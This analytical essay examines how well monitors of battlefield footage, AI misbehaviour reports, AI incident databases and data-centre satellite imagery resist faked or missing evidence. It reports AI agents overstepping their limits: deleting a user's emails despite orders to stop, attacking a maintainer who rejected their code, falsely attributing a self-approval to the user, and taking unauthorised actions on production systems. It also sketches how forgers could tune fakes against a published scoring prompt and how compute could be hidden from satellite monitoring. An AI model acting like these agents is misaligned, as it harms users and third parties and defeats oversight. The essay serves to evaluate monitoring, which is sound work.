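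Imagery from a second satellite supplier settled the Bahrain and Al Dhafra cases, and it can also expose conventional censorship. In August 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that Yandex Maps had covered a Russian military site near St Petersburg with copied patches of trees. Images from other suppliers showed the buildings underneath. The Federation of American Scientists worries that AI will make such edits seamless, so analysts will see nothing suspicious. Comparing suppliers would still reveal the edit, but only to someone who already had a reason to check.

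The check has limits. Two platforms that license the same photograph count as one source. Soar Atlas notes that capturing and releasing a new image can take days or weeks. Resolution also varies, with pixels about 30 centimetres wide in the best commercial images and about 10 metres wide in free ones. A crater 30 metres across covers nearly 8,000 pixels in the best commercial images but only about seven in free ones. Free images can confirm that an oil terminal burned, but they are too coarse to show a man with a flag.

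Footage from several angles is harder to fake than footage from one, because every detail has to agree from each position. Investigators expect an event in a crowded place to have been filmed from more than one angle. For the flag videos, a useful test is whether one unbroken shot connects the soldier to the landmark, since the makers tend to cut between a close-up and a wide view. More footage doesn't guarantee an answer. Newsrooms published amendments and editors' notes after conflicting analyses of the Al-Ahli hospital explosion, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

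Analysts can see what someone changed in an image or video by comparing it with the original file. Comparing the Vantor picture with its original immediately showed that the fire had been enlarged. In the Bilyi Kolodyaz case, a Russian blogger suggested that the original clip had come from a private chat used by the unit's commander, which would explain why outsiders had no copy to compare. Monitors usually collect the reposted version and have to ask a person for the original.

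Contacting witnesses or visiting the site provides evidence that the maker of a fake doesn't control. This settled the Lancaster case in ninety minutes. In a war, these checks take longer, can endanger witnesses, and depend on existing relationships, such as those ACLED builds with local journalists and aid groups.

Only the first of these checks is easy to automate. The others take a person hours per item, so a team can apply them to only a handful of reports a day. Its recall therefore depends as much on which reports it chooses to check as on how well it checks them.

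### Why caught fakes are a poor sample

The Ukrainian videos prove that a false clip can pass geolocation. They do not show how often this happens, because a fake that nobody detected is still recorded on a map or in a database as a real event.

ISW concludes from its 35 videos that AI models still struggle to produce convincing soldiers, but analysts picked out those videos largely because the soldiers looked unconvincing. Fakes without visible flaws such as melting flags would not be among the 35. ISW also says that the true number of fakes is probably higher and that the clips are getting better at passing detection software.

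The trend is uncertain for a similar reason. The rise from eight videos in June to 14 in August may mean that Russian sources made more, or that analysts looked harder once they knew what to look for. The starting point is also unclear. ISW's September report dates the first flag video it observed to 11 June, but UNITED24 Media's *Russia turns to AI-made victory videos as battlefield gains in Ukraine stall* quotes an ISW assessment of 11 May that described such footage. Some of the 35 videos may also be authentic, since software confirmed only 10 as fabricated.

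The short times to exposure are biased in the same way. The Pentagon picture was exposed in under an hour, the Lancaster one in about ninety minutes and the Bilyi Kolodyaz clip in a day. Fakes that take a year to expose will be missing from any list of 2026 cases, and fakes about obscure places may never attract anyone patient enough to check them.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. The same method could help estimate how many fabricated clips go undetected. Suppose analysts checking by eye suspect 35 clips, and software run separately over every clip from the front flags 20, including 10 of the analysts' 35. If the software catches the same share of all fakes, there are about 70 in total, of which 25 are on neither list. This assumes that every listed clip is fake and that a fake missed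 by one method is no more likely to be missed by the other. Good fakes probably escape both, so 70 would be an underestimate. ISW's published figures can't be used for this estimate because they give software results only for clips its analysts already suspected.

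## Monitors that track AI misuse, AI misbehaviour and computing power

Researchers who track how AI systems behave seldom have evidence as independent as the satellite images that analysts can often buy to check a video from the front line. Much of their evidence consists of screenshots posted by strangers, or news stories about such screenshots. Researchers who track computing power have better independent evidence, because large data centres are visible in satellite images. Each monitor can be assessed by asking what someone would have to fake to get a false event into its records.

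### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory looks for cases in which an AI system acted against its user's wishes. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) gives two reasons for building it: models may behave differently in tests, and databases built from news reports miss technical mishaps that cause no deaths. The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but also counts "scheming-related" behaviour that isn't covert, such as an agent openly ignoring an order to stop.

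The system works in four steps:

1. **Collection.** Software gathers posts on X that mention an AI system along with a word suggesting deception or a reaction such as shock. The post must include an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. **Screening.** A cheap language model discards posts that clearly have nothing to do with misbehaving AI. Its prompt tells it to keep doubtful ones.
3. **Scoring.** A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each remaining post and its images and scores the evidence from 0 to 9.
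4. **Merging.** Software groups the posts that scored 5 or more and describe the same event. The researchers also checked 14 viral stories by hand.

| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 (about three-quarters) scored 5, the lowest qualifying score. Of the 182 stronger cases, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. None scored 9. Under the rubric, a 5 means that the post contains clear evidence and that misbehaviour is a more likely explanation than an ordinary error, but that there is some reservation, such as partial evidence, minor behaviour or "some credibility concerns" about the report.

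### What the safeguards can catch

Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways a report could mislead them, and a response to each:

- **Fake transcripts.** The prompt tells the scoring model to filter out promotions, scams, memes and jokes, and to judge whether the evidence is plausible.
- **False or exaggerated claims.** The model marks a post down if the context is unclear or the user probably misread what happened.
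- **Ordinary errors.** If in doubt, the model must assume a mundane mistake.
- **Experiments.** The model labels posts about tests and research, and the researchers leave them out of the count.

These rules should remove many jokes and misunderstandings. But the model judges each post only by its contents, and a careful forger would make a modest, plausible claim without humour or promotion. The researchers published their scoring prompt and named the model, which scored the same post almost identically each time (a consistency of 0.98, where 1 is perfect). A forger could therefore revise a fake until it passed, as Shafee and colleagues did against a threat filter. Publishing the prompt was still reasonable, since outsiders couldn't otherwise check the method.

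The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. Two experts scored each post with the same rubric, and their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts' combined scores was 0.77. This shows that the model scores posts much as the experts do, but not that the posts are authentic, because the experts and the model saw the same text and images. A good forgery would have fooled both and still produced high agreement.

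The test also can't be used to estimate a false positive rate for live data, because the researchers picked many of the 52 posts as examples of particular behaviours. Only 0.5% of screened posts in the live stream scored 5 or more, so even a small error rate could account for a large share of them. If 1% of the screened posts were hoaxes and one hoax in ten scored 5 or more, hoaxes would make up about a fifth of the 895 credible reports.

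### Shared links and screenshots

Some posts link to a conversation on the chatbot company's website. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that such links "cannot be doctored or faked". This is nearly right about the text, because if the monitor opens the link itself and the page is on the company's site, the model did produce those words.

But the link doesn't show everything that led to them. The user's account settings may contain instructions that don't appear on the shared page. A user can also ask the same question fifty times and share the one strange answer. Any steering within the conversation will be visible, but somebody has to read a long chat closely enough to notice it. A shared link therefore proves that a conversation took place, but not that the behaviour arose without the user's help, which the Observatory would need to show to support its claim to find misbehaviour in ordinary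 use.

Links also miss many of the most interesting cases. Most of the behaviours that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe in detail involve agents, such as one that kept deleting a user's emails after being told several times to stop. Coding agents work in a terminal or an editor, not a chatbot page, so their users post screenshots. A terminal shows plain text, so anyone can fake a screenshot by typing into one, without an image generator.

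Some incidents have better support because other people hold records of them. In the only case that scored 8, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. After a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which didn't call for an attack. Faking the incident would have required Shambaugh's cooperation or a real attack on him. The instructions are the weakest evidence because the owner had an interest in how they looked.

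### How few fakes would change the trend

The Observatory's main finding is that the number of incidents it counted per month rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in its first month to 319 in its last. Over the same period, posts that passed screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue from these comparisons that more talk about AI doesn't explain the whole rise.

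If genuine incidents had grown only as fast as the screened posts, the last month would have had about 110 of them, and about 210 fabricated incidents would account for the rest. That is under seven fakes a day over the month's 32 days, and about 0.4% of the 53,449 posts screened. Each fake would need a different story, or the software would merge them, but a language model can write 210 such stories in an afternoon.

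The calculation shows that the rise would take few resources to fake, but there is no evidence that anyone faked it. The rise has an obvious innocent explanation, because companies released several more capable coding agents during those five months and many people started using them. The researchers also cite changes in what people bother to report as a possible explanation. The published significance test gives a probability of about five in a trillion that chance alone would produce such a rise, which rules out random variation but not a deliberate campaign.

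The Observatory could estimate how many of its incidents are fake by checking a random sample. It could draw 60 incidents, ask the people who posted them for the complete session logs, and ask the AI companies to confirm that those sessions exist. If all 60 held up, the share of fakes in the count would probably be under 5%. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest contacting the people behind reports when the use of the data demands it. They compare the Observatory to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Regulators find those reports valuable even though they can't vouch for each one. The comparison is fairer for spotting new kinds of problem than for counting them.

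### The summer of 2026

The Observatory has kept counting. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice June's number. The exact figures were 306 and 158, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. It put the total at 1,664 by 9 August. (Eastern Eye describes a similar figure as the count for 2026 alone, while the text of the Chinese report reads as a running total.)

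Most of July's "near doubling" was a recovery from a low June. The Observatory recorded about 10.5 incidents a day in March, 5.3 in June, 9.9 in July and 11.3 over the 30 days to 7 August. The peak rate rose by less than a tenth over five months, although people surely gave AI agents more work in that time. Agents may have become better behaved per task, or people may have got tired of posting about them. Publicity may also have contributed to the July rise, because that summer's news stories about rogue agents gave people a reason to look for incidents and report them.

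Eastern Eye also reports that software developers posted most of the year's cases, that most caused no significant harm, and that the Observatory considers its figures a likely undercount. The Observatory counts an incident only if somebody notices it, recognises it and posts about it on X. In one recorded incident, an agent called OpenClaw removed an Australian gym member from a waiting list so that its user could have the place.

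### Critics and cross-checks

Dividing the 698 incidents by the 183,420 X posts doesn't give a rate of AI misbehaviour, because the posts only had to pass a lenient filter and many contain no evidence about any AI system's behaviour. Bordoloi makes this mistake in a column for the Indian site Sify, objecting that incidents make up only 0.39% of the reports, so AI systems behaved properly 99.61% of the time, even in a sample skewed towards trouble.

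Bordoloi is right that the sample is self-selected and that a random sample of chats would give a better estimate of how common the behaviour is. Only the AI companies could draw one, and it would have to be large. If the behaviour is as rare as Bordoloi argues, the 100 users suggested in the column would probably produce no incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that transcripts can't establish how often a behaviour occurs across all deployments.

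Bordoloi also objects that "scheming" implies intent, when a misunderstood instruction or lost context would explain all 698 cases. The researchers partly concede this too, saying that the worst harms, such as deleted databases, may come from limited ability rather than a hidden goal. Bordoloi's explanation is strained for some cases, such as when an agent writes a message approving its own plan and then tells the user that the user sent it. The agent may have lost track of who said what, but that isn't the natural reading. Still, authenticity checks wouldn't catch the kind of error Bordoloi describes, because a genuine transcript can be put in the wrong category.

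Tommy Shaffer Shane has publicly answered a different objection, that such behaviour happens only in laboratories. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) quotes him as saying of real-world incidents, "There is evidence that they already are."

Company disclosures provide a partial check on the Observatory's claims, because companies can read their own logs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* analyses cases reported by Hugging Face and OpenAI, by Anthropic, and by the UK AI Security Institute, in which frontier models took unauthorised actions against real systems. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, lists three incidents reported by Anthropic in which Claude models gained access to organisations' production systems. These reports make the Observatory's claims more believable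 in general, but they don't confirm any particular post. Several of the incidents also began in security tests, which the Observatory tries to exclude.

They also suggest that public posts capture little of what happens. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. "Episode" may include trivial events during training, so that number and the Observatory's 1,664 don't measure the same thing. Disclosures are also biased. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that they depend on how much a company spends on detection, and that reporting criteria may change. A company that searches more thoroughly will report more incidents even if its models haven't changed.

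### News-fed databases of AI harm

Few laws require companies to report AI incidents, and fewer make the reports public. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes existing reporting duties in the EU and California as narrow and fragmented. Databases of AI misuse and malfunction therefore rely mostly on the press. A fabricator who wants to get a false event into such a database has to fool a journalist or find an outlet that will repeat the claim without checking it.

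The AI Incident Database is the more selective of the two best-known examples. Members of the public submit news reports, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new incidents from May to July 2026, or fewer than two a day, which is few enough for people to read properly. Editors also word their titles cautiously. In one title on the front page in September, they wrote that a former police officer in California had "reportedly" used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing, although he had already pleaded guilty, and a guilty plea would be extremely hard to fake.

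Human editing limits coverage. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, databases of this kind miss unreported cases and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Atherton cautions that clusters in the roundup partly reflect what the editors chose to research, so the clusters don't measure how often a harm occurs.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes a largely automated process in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini removes the ones that seem irrelevant, and GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The models next classify each article separately,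 and the monitor uses the majority label. A third model writes a title and summary from three articles, choosing them partly by how highly each outlet ranks in its country, and decides whether the event matches an existing entry.

No one in this process checks whether the story is true, and the OECD states that it doesn't verify the information independently. GPT-4o judges whether an article describes harm from AI, which a false article can also do. The majority vote helps only if the articles have separate sources, but outlets often rewrite the same agency report.

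The title of an OECD entry dated 9 July 2026 states as fact that Claude Fable 5 led to mass layoffs of developers at a software company. According to the entry's summary, the story comes from a viral Reddit post, which claimed that a mid-sized firm had dismissed over 90% of its development team. The post may be accurate, but the entry doesn't name the firm, so nobody can check the claim with it. If the post was invented, one piece of writing and one outlet in need of a story were enough to get a false event recorded.

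Like the claim in the Reddit entry, the Observatory's July figures gained authority as they moved between monitors. News outlets covered the figures, and the OECD's software then logged the coverage as a single incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The generated explanation lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms, although the Observatory had stressed that most of its cases did little damage. The Observatory's figures and the OECD entry rest on the same X posts, so citing them as two sources would count those posts twice.

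Corrections may not reach the original entry. The software adds new articles to an entry for only four days after the event, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate entries. The software also writes the summary when it creates the entry, so if a newspaper exposed a hoax a week later, the original summary could remain unchanged, and the exposure might appear as a new event or not at all. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which are hard to forge, and an open submission form, which would let a fabricator submit a false report without getting it past a journalist.

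### Duplicates, attention and real growth in misuse

Real stories can distort these counts more than invented ones do. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. One of the researchers also worked on the Observatory.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD entries that matched | 8 | 77 |
| Separate individual cases among them | 1 | 3 |
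| AI Incident Database entries that matched | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated conversations with such a reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The 77 OECD entries came down to three cases after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. One death can produce a news story, then a lawsuit, then a settlement, and under the four-day rule each could become a new entry. Counting the raw entries would have shown nearly a tenfold increase.

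The estimate in the last row extends OpenAI's figures on users who show signs of suicidal intent, and on how its models respond, to other chatbots. It rests on some bold assumptions, including that users of other products behave like ChatGPT's. By this estimate, the number of conversations in which people sought help with such thoughts rose about threefold, from 4 million to 12 million, while the number of bad replies rose only about 1.7-fold. This changes the conclusion, because the average conversation became safer even as total harm grew, which a count of news stories could not have shown.

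Media attention distorts the counts in two directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that incident reports rise when AI is in the news, which makes them seem to follow usage, and that each incident gets less coverage as AI becomes ordinary. The paper suggests that under-reporting heavily outweighs the publicity effect. The OECD says on its monitor's page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This fits either explanation, because AI news now includes a great many product launches and stories about share prices.

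*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to correct for attention with data from Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a subject. It also corrects for delay, since a report can come days or months after the event. The attention correction is sensible, but it can remove a real increase. If voice-cloning scams doubled, victims and their families would search for information about them, and a model that treats searches as only a measure of attention would discount part of the rise.

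Deliberate misuse is the hardest to count. Mengesha and colleagues' method couldn't classify trends in AI-assisted cyber attacks or deepfake scams, because attackers declare nothing and failed attacks go unreported. A misuse tracker also has to establish that the attacker used AI, which is often uncertain even when the harm is clear, as with the picture of the damaged bridge in Lancaster. Victims may have a reason to say it was AI. For example, an employee who sent money to a criminal would rather have been fooled by a perfect copy of the boss's voice than by an ordinary phone call. Victims can make this claim without fabricating evidence, and reporters often can't disprove it.

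Overlap between databases makes totals unreliable too. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 7,027 from the OECD and 1,478 from a third repository, AIAAIC, without removing incidents that appeared in more than one. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to sort AI Incident Database reports by type of risk, and a pilot that compared eight models with two expert reviewers. Sorting makes the data easier to use, but the pilot, like the Observatory's 52-post test, can show only whether the models classify reports as the experts do. The tool doesn't check whether the reports are true, so false ones will stay in the tracker.

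Wrong dates in AI-written news articles are a particular nuisance for these monitors, because a misdated event can cause one incident to be counted as two.

### Watching data centres from orbit

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public list of large AI data centres. Its researchers find sites through company announcements, news, social media posts and other databases. They then buy satellite images from suppliers such as Vantor and Airbus, sometimes ordering new images, and also use free ones from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites.

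Three features together separate an AI data centre from a warehouse: rows of cooling units with large fans, backup generators, and an electrical substation. The researchers estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove and convert it to IT power, the electricity that the computers themselves can draw:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lights and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the water flow in a permit.

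Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI says that 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where Epoch could compare its model with another estimate, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that estimate, though Epoch had already used those cases to tune the model. Errors can be much larger if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. The model gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooler for another.

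Researchers can catch many such errors by checking permits. Local governments publish air quality permits for backup generators, which often list the number and size of the generators. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147. Companies tend to build less or later than they plan, so a permit is better evidence of what a company intends than of a working site. The images show whether the site is still only planned or already working.

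### Faking a building and faking a post

Epoch AI puts the cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per GW of IT power, of which $12 billion is for land, buildings and equipment other than computers. At that rate, a 100 MW site with no computers that could pass for a working one would cost $1.2 billion. A decoy wouldn't need real cooling, so it might cost a tenth as much. It would still need a large plot, months of visible construction, generators, a substation and false permits. A drone with a thermal camera, which Epoch AI's researchers sometimes use, could show that the building was cold. By contrast, at the prices TIBlender paid for its models, writing a false post costs well under a cent.

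Fake satellite pictures like those from Google Earth's short-lived tool would do little to mislead Epoch AI, because it gets its images from the companies that took them. A fabricator would have to alter one supplier's archive and then a rival's too.

The text is easier to manipulate than the images. Images rarely show who owns the chips in a building or which company is using them, and Epoch AI says that these arrangements are often secret. Its researchers use AI tools to search for documents, so a planted article could mislead them about a tenant. They usually infer the likely chip model from each owner's known purchases. A company trying to impress investors could overstate its computing power by exaggerating the number of chips in a real building.

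Hiding a site is much cheaper than faking one, so the main weakness of this kind of monitor is that it misses sites. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest has not been deliberately hidden. The researchers concentrate on the United States and on sites that opened in 2024 or later, and they often miss sites under 100 MW.

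Those smaller sites can still be powerful. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by about 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and network, so a 100 MW site could run about 57,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious external fans, and one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Anyone trying to avoid notice could copy that design or move into an existing factory with a good power supply, although the heat from newer chips is making this harder.

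Satellites also can't follow the chips, because a crate of servers looks like any other crate. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and smugglers send chips there through intermediaries. Epoch AI relies on estimates of who bought what, so it could credit smuggled chips to the buyer on paper. It can usefully check the total capacity it finds on the ground against an estimate based on chip sales, but with a range of 30% to 79%, a missing shipment wouldn't show up. Tracing one would take customs records, invoices and company registers, which smugglers already forge.

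Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are even harder to trace because someone can copy them to a few drives. Satellite images may show where a company probably trained a model, but not where the copies went.

### Checking an agreement on AI

Researchers have proposed this kind of tracking as a way to verify international agreements that limit AI development. Nuclear arms control is the usual precedent. Under the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own satellites to check each other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal weapons. Satellites could count missile launchers but not warheads, and the agreements limited launchers without limiting the number of warheads. Private groups have since learned to do similar work, including the Federation of American Scientists, which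 now uses commercial satellite images to study missile silos.

An agreement on AI could likewise limit something visible, such as the size of a data centre. Suppose the cap is 500 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI's estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low. A site at the cap would then look larger than 700 MW about one time in ten. If inspectors demanded visits only to sites that looked larger than 700 MW, they would make few false accusations, but a country that built a 600 MW site would have less than a one in three chance of a visit. Permits and electricity data would narrow the margin of error, as would a promise, modelled on SALT, to leave cooling equipment in view.

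A large computing site takes many months to build, so analysts have time to order more images and wait for more evidence. Analysts who monitor explosions or rogue AI agents don't have that time. If someone planted a document about a secret site, analysts would check the location, and if they found only a field, the main cost would be a satellite image.

A government determined to hide a large training run would probably split it across several sites. Eleven 95 MW sites would together exceed 1 GW, yet each would be below the size that Epoch AI expects to find reliably. Linking the sites for a single run is technically awkward but may get easier. A verifier would then need to know where chips go after they leave the factory, which is the stage that open sources cover worst.

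Images also can't show what the computers at a site are doing, because the same building can be used to train a new model in March and answer customers' questions in April. Verifying a limit on the size of training runs, or a ban on some kind of training, would require inspectors inside the building, data from the chips, or employees willing to talk. Of those, only the employees might count as an open source, and their claims would need checking.
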